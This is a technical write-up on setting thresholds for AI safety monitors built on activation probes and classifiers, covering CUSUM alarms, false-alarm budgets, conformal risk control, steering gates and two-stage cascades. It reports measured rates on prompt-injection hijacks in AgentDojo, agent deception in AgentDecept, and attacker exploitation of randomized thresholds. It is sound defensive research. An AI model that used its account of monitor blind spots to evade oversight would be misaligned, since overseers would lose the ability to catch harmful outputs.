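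With a slack of 0.30, the spike in the benign response raises the sum to 0.65, and three ordinary tokens bring it back to zero. In the other response, each of the 30 tokens adds 0.40, so the sum reaches $h = 2$ and triggers the alarm at the fifth token. A 16-token mean with a threshold of 0.60 would take 14 tokens to trigger it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) argues that this delay before the alarm is what matters for a service that streams its output.

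CUSUM's typical error is a false alarm on mild but persistent scores. If every third token of an expert's text scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the sum reaches 2 at the 28th token. If every token scores 0.35, barely above the slack, the sum reaches 2 after 40 tokens.

Published language-model systems mostly apply CUSUM to the model's output probabilities, not to concept scores from activations. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) accumulates the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is, and uses the highest sum as the prompt's score. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM on entropy to detect when a model's reasoning has gone from uncertain to confident.

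*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) also uses token probabilities, along with repeated phrases, to detect when a small model is stuck in a loop. After an alarm, the software deletes the recent text and regenerates it with different settings. This raised accuracy on MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, from 54.7% to 56.4%, but made no difference on a harder set. In a single run on MATH-500, a version without the reset to zero was as accurate as the full system, so the experiment gives no evidence that the CUSUM form helped.

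CUSUM's theoretical guarantees don't automatically apply here either. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on real output, because of the reset and because scores depend on earlier tokens. Ettifouri and colleagues measured it on both sets of problems. With the same model and formula, they needed a threshold of 11.4 on the first set and 47.7 on the second to keep false alarms to just under 5% of healthy runs.

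## Choosing the threshold that triggers the gate

Once the monitor has one score per passage, the operator has to pick the number at which the gate acts.

### The unit that pays for the alarm

A monitor that compares every token with a threshold raises more false alarms on longer responses, as the maximum does. If 0.1% of harmless tokens pass the threshold, a harmless response of 500 independent tokens has a 39% chance of raising an alarm. Without independence, the per-token rate $p$ only sets limits. For $n$ chances to raise an alarm, Gao gives them as

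$$p \le R \le \min(1,\ np)$$

where $R$ is the false-alarm rate per response. Here the limits are 0.1% and 50%. The rate is 0.1% if all the tokens of a response pass the threshold together, so that one response in 1,000 raises 500 alarms at once. It is 50% if no response ever has more than one high token, because every false alarm then falls in a different response. A nurse would have to read 500 times as many answers in one case as in the other, although the per-token rate is the same. Scoring more tokens gives a more precise $p$ but doesn't narrow these limits.

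The operator could divide the allowed false-alarm rate per response by the number of tokens. For a 1% rate and 500-token responses, only one harmless token in 50,000 may then exceed the threshold. This keeps false alarms within the limit however the tokens depend on each other, but if harmless tokens tend to exceed the threshold together, the threshold is much higher than it needs to be and the monitor misses doses unnecessarily. It is better to run the whole monitor on harmless responses with the same mix of lengths as real traffic, keep one score for each response, and set the threshold on those scores.

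False alarms also accumulate over units larger than a response. If 5% of harmless responses raise an alarm, an agent's task with ten independent responses has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with twenty has a 64% chance. The operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate per unit that an alarm affects. The clinic should measure it per answer, but a company that suspends accounts should measure it per account, each of which contains months of conversations.

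Errors are harder to count when an agent retries failed tasks. In one test, Gao treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit. A task with both harmless and harmful attempts counts towards both error rates. It has a false alarm if a harmless attempt scores above the threshold, and a catch if a harmful attempt does. A gate that stops the agent at the first alarm would prevent the later attempts, so its error rates would differ and would need a separate test.

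### From a default of 0.5 to a false-alarm budget

In another invented example, the scores of the clinic's harmless answers follow a bell curve. The scores of answers with doses follow a curve of the same width, centered 2.5 standard deviations higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. As before, 100 of 100,000 answers contain a dose. The table shows six thresholds for this monitor. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of answers with a dose that raise no alarm.

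| Rule for the threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms | Doses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on balanced data | 12.2% | 91% | 12,170 | 91 |
| Probability of 0.5, calibrated on balanced data | 10.6% | 89% | 10,550 | 89 |
| Lowest value of 10 × FPR + FNR | 1.5% | 63% | 1,490 | 63 |
| Top 1% of harmless scores | 1.0% | 57% | 1,000 | 57 |
| Best F1 at the real base rate | 0.06% | 23% | 60 | 23 |
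| Probability of 0.5, calibrated at the real base rate | 0.003% | 7% | 3 | 7 |

A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated probability minimises the total number of errors, which is sensible only if a missed dose and a false alarm are equally bad. They aren't for the clinic. The threshold produces 10,550 false alarms if the probabilities were calibrated on balanced data, and it misses 93 of the 100 doses if they are correct for real traffic.

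F1 has a similar problem because its precision term depends on the base rate. For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is about 0.45 on the balanced data and 0.13 on real traffic. A developer who chooses the threshold with the best F1 on a balanced test set and keeps it for real traffic will overwhelm the nurse.

The third rule, a weighted sum of FPR and FNR, is the one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. With $e_i(\tau)$ for the error rate on dataset $i$ at threshold $\tau$, and $w_i$ for its weight, the Google researchers chose

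$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) 2. The paper's dataset overview marks only short ordinary prompts and short attacks for validation. If the researchers used only those, the hard-negative weight had no effect and they minimised 10 × FPR + FNR.

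These weights combine how common attacks are with how costly each error is. With $\pi$ for the base rate, the expected cost per prompt is

$$(1-\pi)\, c_{\text{false}}\, \text{FPR} + \pi\, c_{\text{miss}}\, \text{FNR}$$

Suppose a threshold is chosen by weighting the false-positive rate 10 times as heavily as the false-negative rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, this weighting implies that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the figure rises to about 10,000 if one prompt in 100,000 is an attack. An operator who copies the weighting but faces a different base rate of attacks therefore adopts a different judgement about how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm.

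The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the probe design they selected, the change increased the false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. It reduced the miss rate from 17% to 9% for short attacks and from 39% to 26% for attacks spread over several turns.

A weighted sum doesn't cap the false-alarm rate, because enough extra catches can always offset more false alarms. With the final weights, the rate on short ordinary prompts ranged from 0.1% to 1.9% across probes. The researchers also tried a metric with hard limits on the false-alarm rate but found its sudden jumps confusing. The jumps make probe designs harder to compare, but an operator who has promised to keep false alarms below a certain rate still needs a hard limit.

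With a false-alarm budget $\alpha$, the task becomes

$$\max_t\ \text{TPR}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(t) \le \alpha$$

The right threshold is the lowest one that keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget. Finding it requires only harmless responses. With 1,000 harmless responses and a budget of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten responses score above it.

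### A threshold with a confidence level

A threshold set from a small sample can, by chance, allow more false alarms than the budget permits. Suppose the clinic scores 100 harmless answers and sets the threshold so that exactly five lie above it. In about 62% of such samples, the real false-alarm rate would be more than 5%.

Gao's rule limits that risk. Sort the $m$ harmless scores from highest to lowest, and let $T_r$ be the $r$-th highest. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above $T_r$. The real false-alarm rate at $T_r$ exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ answers came from the top $\alpha$ of all harmless answers. If no scores are tied, the chance of that is

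$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{k} \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{m-k}$$

The operator picks the largest $r$ for which this chance is at most $\delta$ (5% for 95% confidence). Gao writes the same condition as a quantile of the beta distribution and notes that the idea predates language-model monitoring. It comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a set limit.

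With 100 harmless answers and a 5% false-alarm budget, the rule sets the threshold at the second-highest score, while the simple quantile sets it at the sixth-highest. With 372 answers, the rule uses the 12th-highest score and the simple quantile uses the 19th. The relative gap shrinks as the sample grows.

The smallest usable sample is the one where only the highest score qualifies. All $m$ answers then fall below the top $\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$, so

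$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 independent harmless units for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A threshold set with the minimum amount of data is often poor. In the bell-curve example, a threshold at the highest of 299 scores typically catches about 37% of doses, while the exact 1% threshold catches 57%. With 3,000 harmless answers, the threshold would be the 21st-highest score and would typically catch about half. More data beyond that can gain the clinic only a few more percentage points, because the two curves overlap. Gao distinguishes this overlap from a shortage of data and from a mismatch between the calibration data and real traffic. More data of the same kind fixes only the shortage.

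When the concept is rare, nearly every random answer is harmless. Treating all traffic as harmless, without labelling it, therefore barely changes the false-alarm limit, because the share of all answers that raise an alarm is at least $(1-\pi)$ times the FPR. But at a base rate of 0.1%, 2,995 random answers would include about three with doses. One of them may well have the highest score and set the threshold, which would then miss most of the other answers with doses. Labelling just the highest-scoring answers avoids most of that problem.

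The rule requires the monitor to flag only scores strictly above the threshold. Suppose rounding in 16-bit formats gives 40 of 299 harmless answers a score of exactly 1, making the threshold 1. If the monitor also flagged scores equal to 1, it would flag about 13% of harmless answers. With the strict comparison it would flag nothing, so the false-alarm limit would hold but the monitor would be useless. Gao's earlier code also flagged scores equal to the threshold. Correcting it changed no decision, because no test score equalled its threshold.

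**Too little data.** With fewer harmless units than the minimum, no finite score qualifies, so Gao sets the threshold to infinity and calls this abstaining. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so the absence of false alarms isn't evidence that it works. One of the four benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless units available, too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget, which requires 29. An operator with too little data still has to decide how to handle traffic in the meantime. The clinic could send every answer to the nurse, or release them all and accept that it has no monitor.

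The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The operator fixed the probe, layer and aggregation rule before looking at the calibration scores. Trying ten probes on the same 299 answers and keeping the one with the lowest threshold would break this.
- The harmless units are independent. If 299 answers come from 30 conversations, they don't count as 299 units.
- Future harmless units come from the same distribution. New types of patients can break this assumption, and so can a change to the model.

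The last assumption fails easily, and the clinic cannot detect the failure from the calibration data. The guarantee also applies only to traffic as a whole, so the false alarm rate for one group of patients could be far above 1% while the average stays within the limit. To hold the limit for each of five departments, with 95% confidence for all five together, the clinic needs 459 harmless answers from each.

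### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, makes a weaker promise and needs less data. It limits the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. With $L_i(t)$ for the loss on calibration unit $i$ at threshold $t$, and $B$ for the largest possible loss, the operator takes the lowest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

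Adding $B$ treats the next unit as the worst possible case. For false alarms, $L_i$ is 1 if harmless response $i$ raises an alarm and 0 if not, and $B$ is 1. With 99 harmless responses and a budget of 1%, none may raise an alarm, because one alarm would bring the left side to 2%.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units for 95% confidence | Harmless units for conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
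| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The smaller numbers are possible because the guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate over many calibration sets. With 19 harmless responses, that average is at most 5%, but about 38% of calibration sets produce a threshold with a rate above 5%. An operator who calibrates once and runs the monitor for a year depends on a single threshold, and would probably prefer the version with a confidence level.

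Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues apply risk control to live monitoring in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). According to Gao, they use both the conformal and the high-probability versions. They take their scores from verifiers, which check a model's output, rather than from activation probes. They flag an output sequence if any step crosses the threshold, so a sequence with several crossings still counts as one alarm. The mathematics doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so an operator could use a probe in the same way.

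The average guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the calibration sequences and the next one must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent sequences from a stable source are exchangeable, but a gradual change in what users ask breaks this condition. Gao points out that the high-confidence threshold also requires independence.

The same formula can limit misses. The operator calibrates on responses that contain a dose, counts a loss of 1 for each one the monitor misses, and takes the highest threshold that stays within the limit. But one threshold usually can't keep both false alarms and misses within their limits. In the bell-curve example, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate misses 43% of the responses that contain a dose, however the operator chooses it.

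### Stopping, blocking and escalating

Stopping generation partway saves the compute for the rest of the answer, but if the answer is streamed, readers have already seen the start. Blocking a flagged answer prevents readers from seeing any of it, but every reader has to wait for the monitor, including the great majority whose answers raise no alarm. With either method, a false alarm deprives the reader of a useful answer.

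If the gate escalates answers to a person or a slower check, the reviewer's capacity determines the false-alarm budget. If the clinic's nurse can read 500 of every 100,000 answers, and up to 100 may contain a dose, that leaves room for 400 false alarms, a budget of about 0.4%. The clinic could also use two gates on the same score, with a lower threshold for review and a higher one for blocking. Each gate needs its own false-alarm budget, and the blocking gate needs more calibration data because its budget is smaller.

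A gate that triggers on the right cases can still make results worse. Gao cites work by Vasudev and colleagues on AI agents, where a critic that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94 could still reduce the agents' success when allowed to intervene. An intervention can cause a task to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, so the operator has to measure results with the gate switched on.

### Steering the model at flagged tokens

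A gate can also change what the model writes next. Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activation, and a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of it:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \lambda\, g(h_t)\, v$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, compare two existing gates of this kind. CAST is a hard gate, which is 1 if the activation is close enough to a condition vector and 0 otherwise. DSAS uses a probe's output as $g$. With a hard threshold of 0.80, a token at 0.79 gets no steering and a token at 0.81 gets all of it. DSAS treats the two almost alike, but it also gives a slight push to harmless tokens with low scores.

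Both gates apply the whole vector once they open. Fereidouni and colleagues add a gate for each entry of the activation. It models the entry's values on unwanted and wanted text as two bell curves, and steers the entry only if

$$p(\text{unwanted} \mid h_{t,d}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $h_{t,d}$ is entry $d$ of the activation. A second test removes entries that carry little information about the concept. With 700 examples of each kind, an entry stays only if its own AUROC is below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

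The cut-off of 1/2 assumes that unwanted and wanted text are equally common. If only one token in 1,000 were toxic, an entry exactly at the cut-off would have an actual probability of about 0.001 of indicating toxicity. This matters less here than for a blocking gate, because the token-level gate has already selected suspicious tokens and a false alarm changes only a few entries.

The gates were tested on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table shows the share of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic, with each method limited in how much it could reduce the model's general ability.

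| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with entry gates | 2.14% | 2.12% |

For DSAS on Gemma, the entry gates lowered the toxicity rate from 3.52% to 0.48%. The published results don't include how often the token-level gate opened on harmless text. The experiments measured its side effects indirectly, through fluency and a general knowledge test. Gemma's average probability for the right answer on that test was 0.586 without steering, 0.570 with CAST and 0.569 with CAST plus the entry gates. So with CAST on Gemma, the entry gates reduced toxicity further but didn't restore any of the lost performance on the knowledge test.

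Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, set the threshold from a budget of steered tokens. Their simpler gate scores how well each token's activation matches the wanted behaviour, and steers the lowest-scoring share $p$ of tokens. Their other gate, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. With $e_t$ for how far the token falls short of a target, in standard deviations, it steers with probability

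$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

clipped to between 0 and 1. Take $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$, $\kappa_i = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A single token one standard deviation short of the target has a 32% chance of steering. After 20 such tokens in a row, the chance is 48%. CLABS therefore spends more of its budget on a long drift than on one odd token.

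On two open-weight models, both gates changed behaviour two to three times as much as random steering at the smallest budgets. When the aim was to make text sound fearful or sad, CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved around 90% of the effect of steering them all. It also damaged the text less than random steering or steering every token. On a set of instructions, Gemma 2 2B's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better) was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 with CLABS on half the tokens, 30.2 with random steering on half, and 41.2 with steering on every token.

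If the budget allows a gate to steer 20% of tokens, the gate can steer 20% of the tokens in a completely harmless text and still meet the budget, even though its per-token false-positive rate on that text is 20%. An operator who wants to avoid steering harmless text would have to set the threshold using harmless text.

Eshraghi and colleagues calibrated every gate with steering switched on. Other operators should do the same, because steering one token changes the later activations that the gate reads, so a threshold set on unsteered text can trigger the gate at a different rate in use. Conformal risk control requires that the loss never increase as the threshold rises. This feedback can violate that requirement, since fewer interventions early in a text may lead to more later.

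### Rules that combine concepts

The clinic wants to hold answers that recommend a dose, but not those that repeat a dose from the patient's question. One concept may not separate the two kinds of answer, but a rule that combines several might.

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, built such rules on sparse-autoencoder features. Each concept $c$ has a threshold that maximises balanced accuracy on labelled tokens:

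$$\tau_c = \arg\max_{\tau \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{TPR}_c(\tau) + 1 - \text{FPR}_c(\tau)\big)$$

The threshold is called soft because a score above it counts by how far it exceeds the threshold. The evidence for the concept is $\max(a - \tau_c,\ 0)$, where $a$ is the score and $\tau_c$ is the threshold, so a score of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.6 gives evidence of 0.3. The software can compute this for single tokens or for the average over a text. If an expert picks the features by hand and has no labels, the threshold defaults to 0, so any activity counts as evidence.

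The rule engine uses the evidence to mark each concept true or false, then applies the rules until they produce nothing new. If "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all true, the rules make "Golden Gate Bridge" true as well, even if no single feature represents that bridge. For safety, the researchers used 14 harm categories from the BeaverTails dataset and wrote rules that classify a text as unsafe if any one category is true.

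On the safety test, the single strongest feature reached a balanced accuracy of 57.9% (chance is 50%). Balanced accuracy rose to 79.2% when each concept combined several features, and to 83.0% when a small decision tree defined each concept. A tree can require slurs and stereotypes to appear together, and can exclude educational uses. Some categories remained hard, such as misinformation, which reached only 62.0%.

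Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, whatever the base rate. In the bell-curve example, maximizing it gives the same threshold as a probability of 0.5 on balanced data, which produces more than 10,000 false alarms. If the 83.0% came from equal error rates, 17% of safe texts would raise an alarm. That rate may be acceptable for a first step in a chain of reasoning, but it is far too high for blocking.

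GAVEL, by Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), also combines activation concepts into safety rules, which the operator can configure and run in real time. Gao describes its alarm unit as the rule event, so limiting each concept's errors wouldn't by itself limit the alarms that reach the operator.

A rule's false-alarm rate can be much higher or lower than those of its concepts. If a rule joins 14 categories with "or" and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the rule's rate is 13% if the errors are independent and 14% at worst. Joining concepts with "and" can lower the rate. If "contains a dose" is wrongly detected in 5% of harmless answers and "tells the reader to do something" in 10%, both are wrongly detected in 0.5% of harmless answers if the errors are independent, and in up to 5% if the errors occur in the same answers. "Not" turns a miss into a false alarm. With the rule "dose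 and not quoting the patient", the gate holds a harmless answer that quotes a dose from the patient if the quotation detector misses the quotation.

The operator can turn the whole rule into one score instead of guessing how the errors combine. The operator subtracts each concept's threshold from its score, then takes the lowest result for "and", takes the highest for "or", and reverses the sign for "not". This works well only if the concepts' scores have comparable scales. The operator then calculates the rule's score for each harmless response and sets one final threshold on those scores, with the same guarantees and sample sizes as before.

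### Two thresholds and a second check

Many of a monitor's errors come from scores near the threshold. A cascade uses two thresholds and sends only the cases between them to a slower classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the slower classifier is a prompted language model:

$$f(S) = \begin{cases} \text{no alarm} & \text{if } p(S) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{alarm} & \text{if } p(S) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

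where $p(S)$ is the probe's score for prompt $S$.

The Google researchers first placed the two thresholds at equal distances from the probe's usual one, then let them vary separately. Their method finds the best pair for each number of language model calls. It starts by sending every prompt to the language model, then reassigns prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, always choosing the end that adds less error per call avoided. Choices at one end don't affect the error at the other, so the method only needs to sort the scores and compare the two ends.

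An operator with a fixed budget for model calls can use exactly that budget by alternating between two neighbouring pairs of thresholds. The researchers warn against alternating at random in a misuse monitor, because an attacker could repeat a request until the monitor applied the more lenient pair. An operator who chooses the pair with the lowest error doesn't need to alternate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04% on the paper's weighted error measure, somewhat better than the selected probe's 2.6%. The cascade of the two did better than either, although the paper shows its error only in a graph. The paper reports that the cascade cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. It describes an operating point that sends 8% of cases to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same point. If all prompts cost the same to check, 8% would mean about a twelfth of the cost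 and 3% about a thirty-third. The one-fiftieth figure may belong to a different pair of thresholds, or the uncertain prompts sent to Flash may be shorter than average.

The cascade's lead in accuracy is also less certain than its saving. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers drew the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which can make the best threshold look better than it would on new data. But the saving is so large that the cascade would be worth using even if it were only as accurate as Flash. Sending even more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the clearest cases.

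For the clinic, suppose 0.02% of harmless answers score above the upper threshold and 2% fall between the two. The language model wrongly flags 5% of those in between. The false-alarm rate of the cascade is then

$$0.0002 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.0012$$

or 0.12%. Of the 100 answers with a dose, suppose 30 score above the upper threshold, 50 fall between, and 20 score below the lower one. If the language model catches 45 of the 50, the nurse gets 75 real doses and about 120 false alarms, so 38% of the alarms are true, compared with 6.5% for the single threshold in the first example. The language model reads only about 2% of all answers.

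The cascade misses the 20 doses below the lower threshold however good the language model is. The clinic can recover some of them by lowering that threshold, but the language model then has to check more answers. The clinic also can't take the language model's 5% error rate from a general test, because the answers between the thresholds confused the probe and may be harder than average for the language model too. To check a 1% limit on false alarms for the whole cascade, the clinic can fix both thresholds and run the cascade on 299 new harmless answers. If none raises an alarm, the clinic can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

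## Measured false-alarm rates

A published false-alarm rate of 1% can mean different things, depending on when the researchers chose the threshold and which texts they counted.

Researchers often score a labelled test set, find the threshold that 1% of its harmless texts exceed, and report how many texts with the concept also exceed it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports its results this way. The false-alarm rate on the test set is then 1% by construction. An operator can't choose a threshold with this method, because it requires labels for the texts that the monitor has yet to judge.

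Gao and Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* both fixed every threshold on separate data, then counted false alarms on new texts. The measured rate can therefore be above or below the target, as it would for an operator.

Companies that run a monitor on live traffic sometimes publish a flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that raises an alarm. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

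$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

Measuring a flag rate requires no labels, and the rate describes real users, but it includes both true and false alarms. For a rare concept, the flag rate is roughly an upper bound on the false-positive rate (FPR).

Many papers give none of these figures. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained linear probes to detect unsafe prompts in several fields and report F1 scores, such as 0.96 for cybersecurity with Llama-3.2-3B. On a balanced test set, that score is consistent with any FPR from 0% to about 9%, so an operator who needs an FPR of 1% or lower can't tell whether the probe would achieve it.

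The table below gives the main published rates. One row comes from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, which counts false alarms per turn but detections per trajectory (the record of a whole task).

| Monitor | Harmless set | Alarm unit | Threshold | False alarms | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, high-stakes inputs, text and activations | Low-stakes inputs | Input | Locked for 5% | 0.7% | 64% |
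| Gao, refusals, text and activations | Requests the model answered | Request | Locked for 5% | 2.4% | 72% |
| Gao, hijacked agent, activations | Cases with a harmless attempt | Case of ten attempts | Locked for 10% | 18.7% | 53% |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, selected probe | Short ordinary prompts | Prompt | Locked on validation data | 0.7% | 91% of short attacks |
| *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* | Low-stakes texts | Text | Set on the test data | 1% | 43% |
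| *AgentDecept*, falsification | Neutral turns | Turn (catches: trajectory) | Set on neutral turns | 2% | 57% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, probe alone | All live traffic | Exchange | Locked | 5.5% flagged | Unknown |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whole system | All live traffic | Query | Locked | 0.05% flagged | Unknown |

### High-stakes inputs

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* calls a text high-stakes if the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. The researchers trained probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic texts, and tested them on six other datasets. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, but the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers consider this too low for a monitor whose false alarms affect users directly. They suggest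 using the probe as a first filter, where a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable.

Real traffic would probably be harder to score than these tests. GPT-4o rated the stakes in each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped texts with a rating from 4 to 7 or a low confidence. An operator has to score those borderline texts too. The smallest test set has only 86 texts, half of them harmless, so one mistake on those gives a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

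Gao compared three monitors on inputs from the same project, with thresholds set in advance by the 95% confidence rule. One monitor uses only text, one uses only activations, and a joint monitor combines their predictions. The published rates are all multiples of 1/302, which suggests 302 inputs of each kind. The inputs probably come from the medical set MT Samples, since its test split has 604 texts, twice 302, and Gao groups the inputs by medical specialty.

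The joint monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. But only about two of the 302 harmless inputs (0.7%) raised an alarm, so the 64% doesn't show how many high-stakes inputs the monitor could catch at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao had only 69 harmless inputs for calibration, and with so few, the rule requires a threshold at the highest of their scores. On average, only one in 70 new harmless inputs would score above that.

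The activation monitor alone caught 50% with 1.0% false alarms, close to the 43% in the earlier paper. If the clinic's monitor had the joint monitor's rates and one answer in 1,000 contained a dose, the nurse would get about 660 false alarms for every 64 true ones.

### Refusals

Gao next tried to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B wrote its first token, whether it would refuse a request. A false alarm was a flagged request that the model went on to answer. The joint monitor had an AUROC of 0.935. At the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 72% of refusals with a measured false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At the threshold set for 10%, it caught 78% with a measured rate of 9.1%.

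A shortage of calibration data explains fewer of the missed refusals here, because Gao had 372 harmless requests. At the stricter 5% setting, the activation monitor caught 72% of refusals and would have caught 75% without the rule's safety margin, so most of the misses come from overlap between the two groups' scores. At the looser setting, it would have caught 81% without the margin, but its false-alarm rate would have been 11.4%, above the budget.

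Of the 969 test requests in the published data, 207 also appear in the training data, which could have inflated the results. Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762. At the stricter threshold, the joint monitor caught 71% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, so the overlap made little difference.

Before looking at the operating points, Gao set a minimum TPR of 80% at both budgets. Neither the high-stakes monitor nor the refusal monitor met this requirement. The minimum was Gao's own choice, and an operator who would otherwise catch nothing might accept 64%. Gao had also seen results on both benchmarks before running these tests, so the tests are weaker evidence than tests on untouched data.

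Gao tried training the refusal probe to rank requests well only in the range below 10% false alarms. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its measured false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the two probes by AUROC would have chosen the one that did worse at that threshold. However, a similar attempt aimed at 5% false alarms reduced the share of refusals caught from 72% to 57%. Gao had also already seen the test results, so the method needs a fresh test.

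### Agents that use tools

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an agent calls a tool whose output contains an attacker's instructions. Gao ran Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and read its activations at layer 14, at the last token of the first request to the model after the poisoned output. Before the agent acted, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. This test counts ten attempts, each with a different random seed, as one unit.

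The test had 75 cases with at least one harmless attempt and 38 with at least one harmful attempt. Some cases had both.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations only | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Joint | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

Thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have raised 14 or more false alarms in fewer than one test in 500. So the two sets probably came from different distributions, even though the agent, the monitor and the attack were the same. The text monitor exceeded the 10% limit by just as much, so the cause is probably not a fault specific to activations.

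The two thresholds for the activation monitor were the second-highest and fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores. Switching from the higher threshold to the lower one raised false alarms from 0 to 14 and catches from 2 to 20. An operator with only 100 calibration cases has few thresholds to choose from in this range, and moving from one to the next can change the number of alarms a lot.

At the 5% threshold, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the chat program Slack, as did every catch by any of the monitors. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall. A company whose agent worked mainly in Slack would have seen a rate close to 14.3%, although the test had too few Slack cases to measure that rate well.

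The joint monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% budget was also higher with ten attempts per case (20.0%) than with one (11.8%). Gao recalibrated the threshold for each number of attempts, so the extra chances to raise an alarm don't explain the increase by themselves. When Gao used only one seed at a time, the joint monitor caught from 0% to 96% of harmful cases, depending on the seed. The AgentDojo figures therefore give little guidance to an operator whose agent runs each task once.

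Gao's last setting, ST-WebAgentBench, has a web agent carry out tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The activation monitor's AUROC for predicting whether the agent would fail was 0.874, but there were only 23 harmless calibration units (here, task templates), so Gao had to abstain at both budgets. The 2,237 scored actions in the test data came from only 173 runs, and only 28 of the test templates were harmless.

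Both agent tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model and one layer, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack in four groups of tasks. Gao required at least 40 cases with a harmful attempt on AgentDojo but got 38, and so classed that test as having insufficient support. The tests show that a locked threshold can fail on agents, but are too small and narrow to estimate how often.

### False alarms by type of traffic

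*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports false alarms separately for different kinds of harmless prompts. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short prompts unrelated to coding, but the ordinary test prompts were about coding. The test also included security questions as hard negatives, such as a request to explain how attackers broke into Equifax in 2017, and very long prompts made of coding questions padded with public code.

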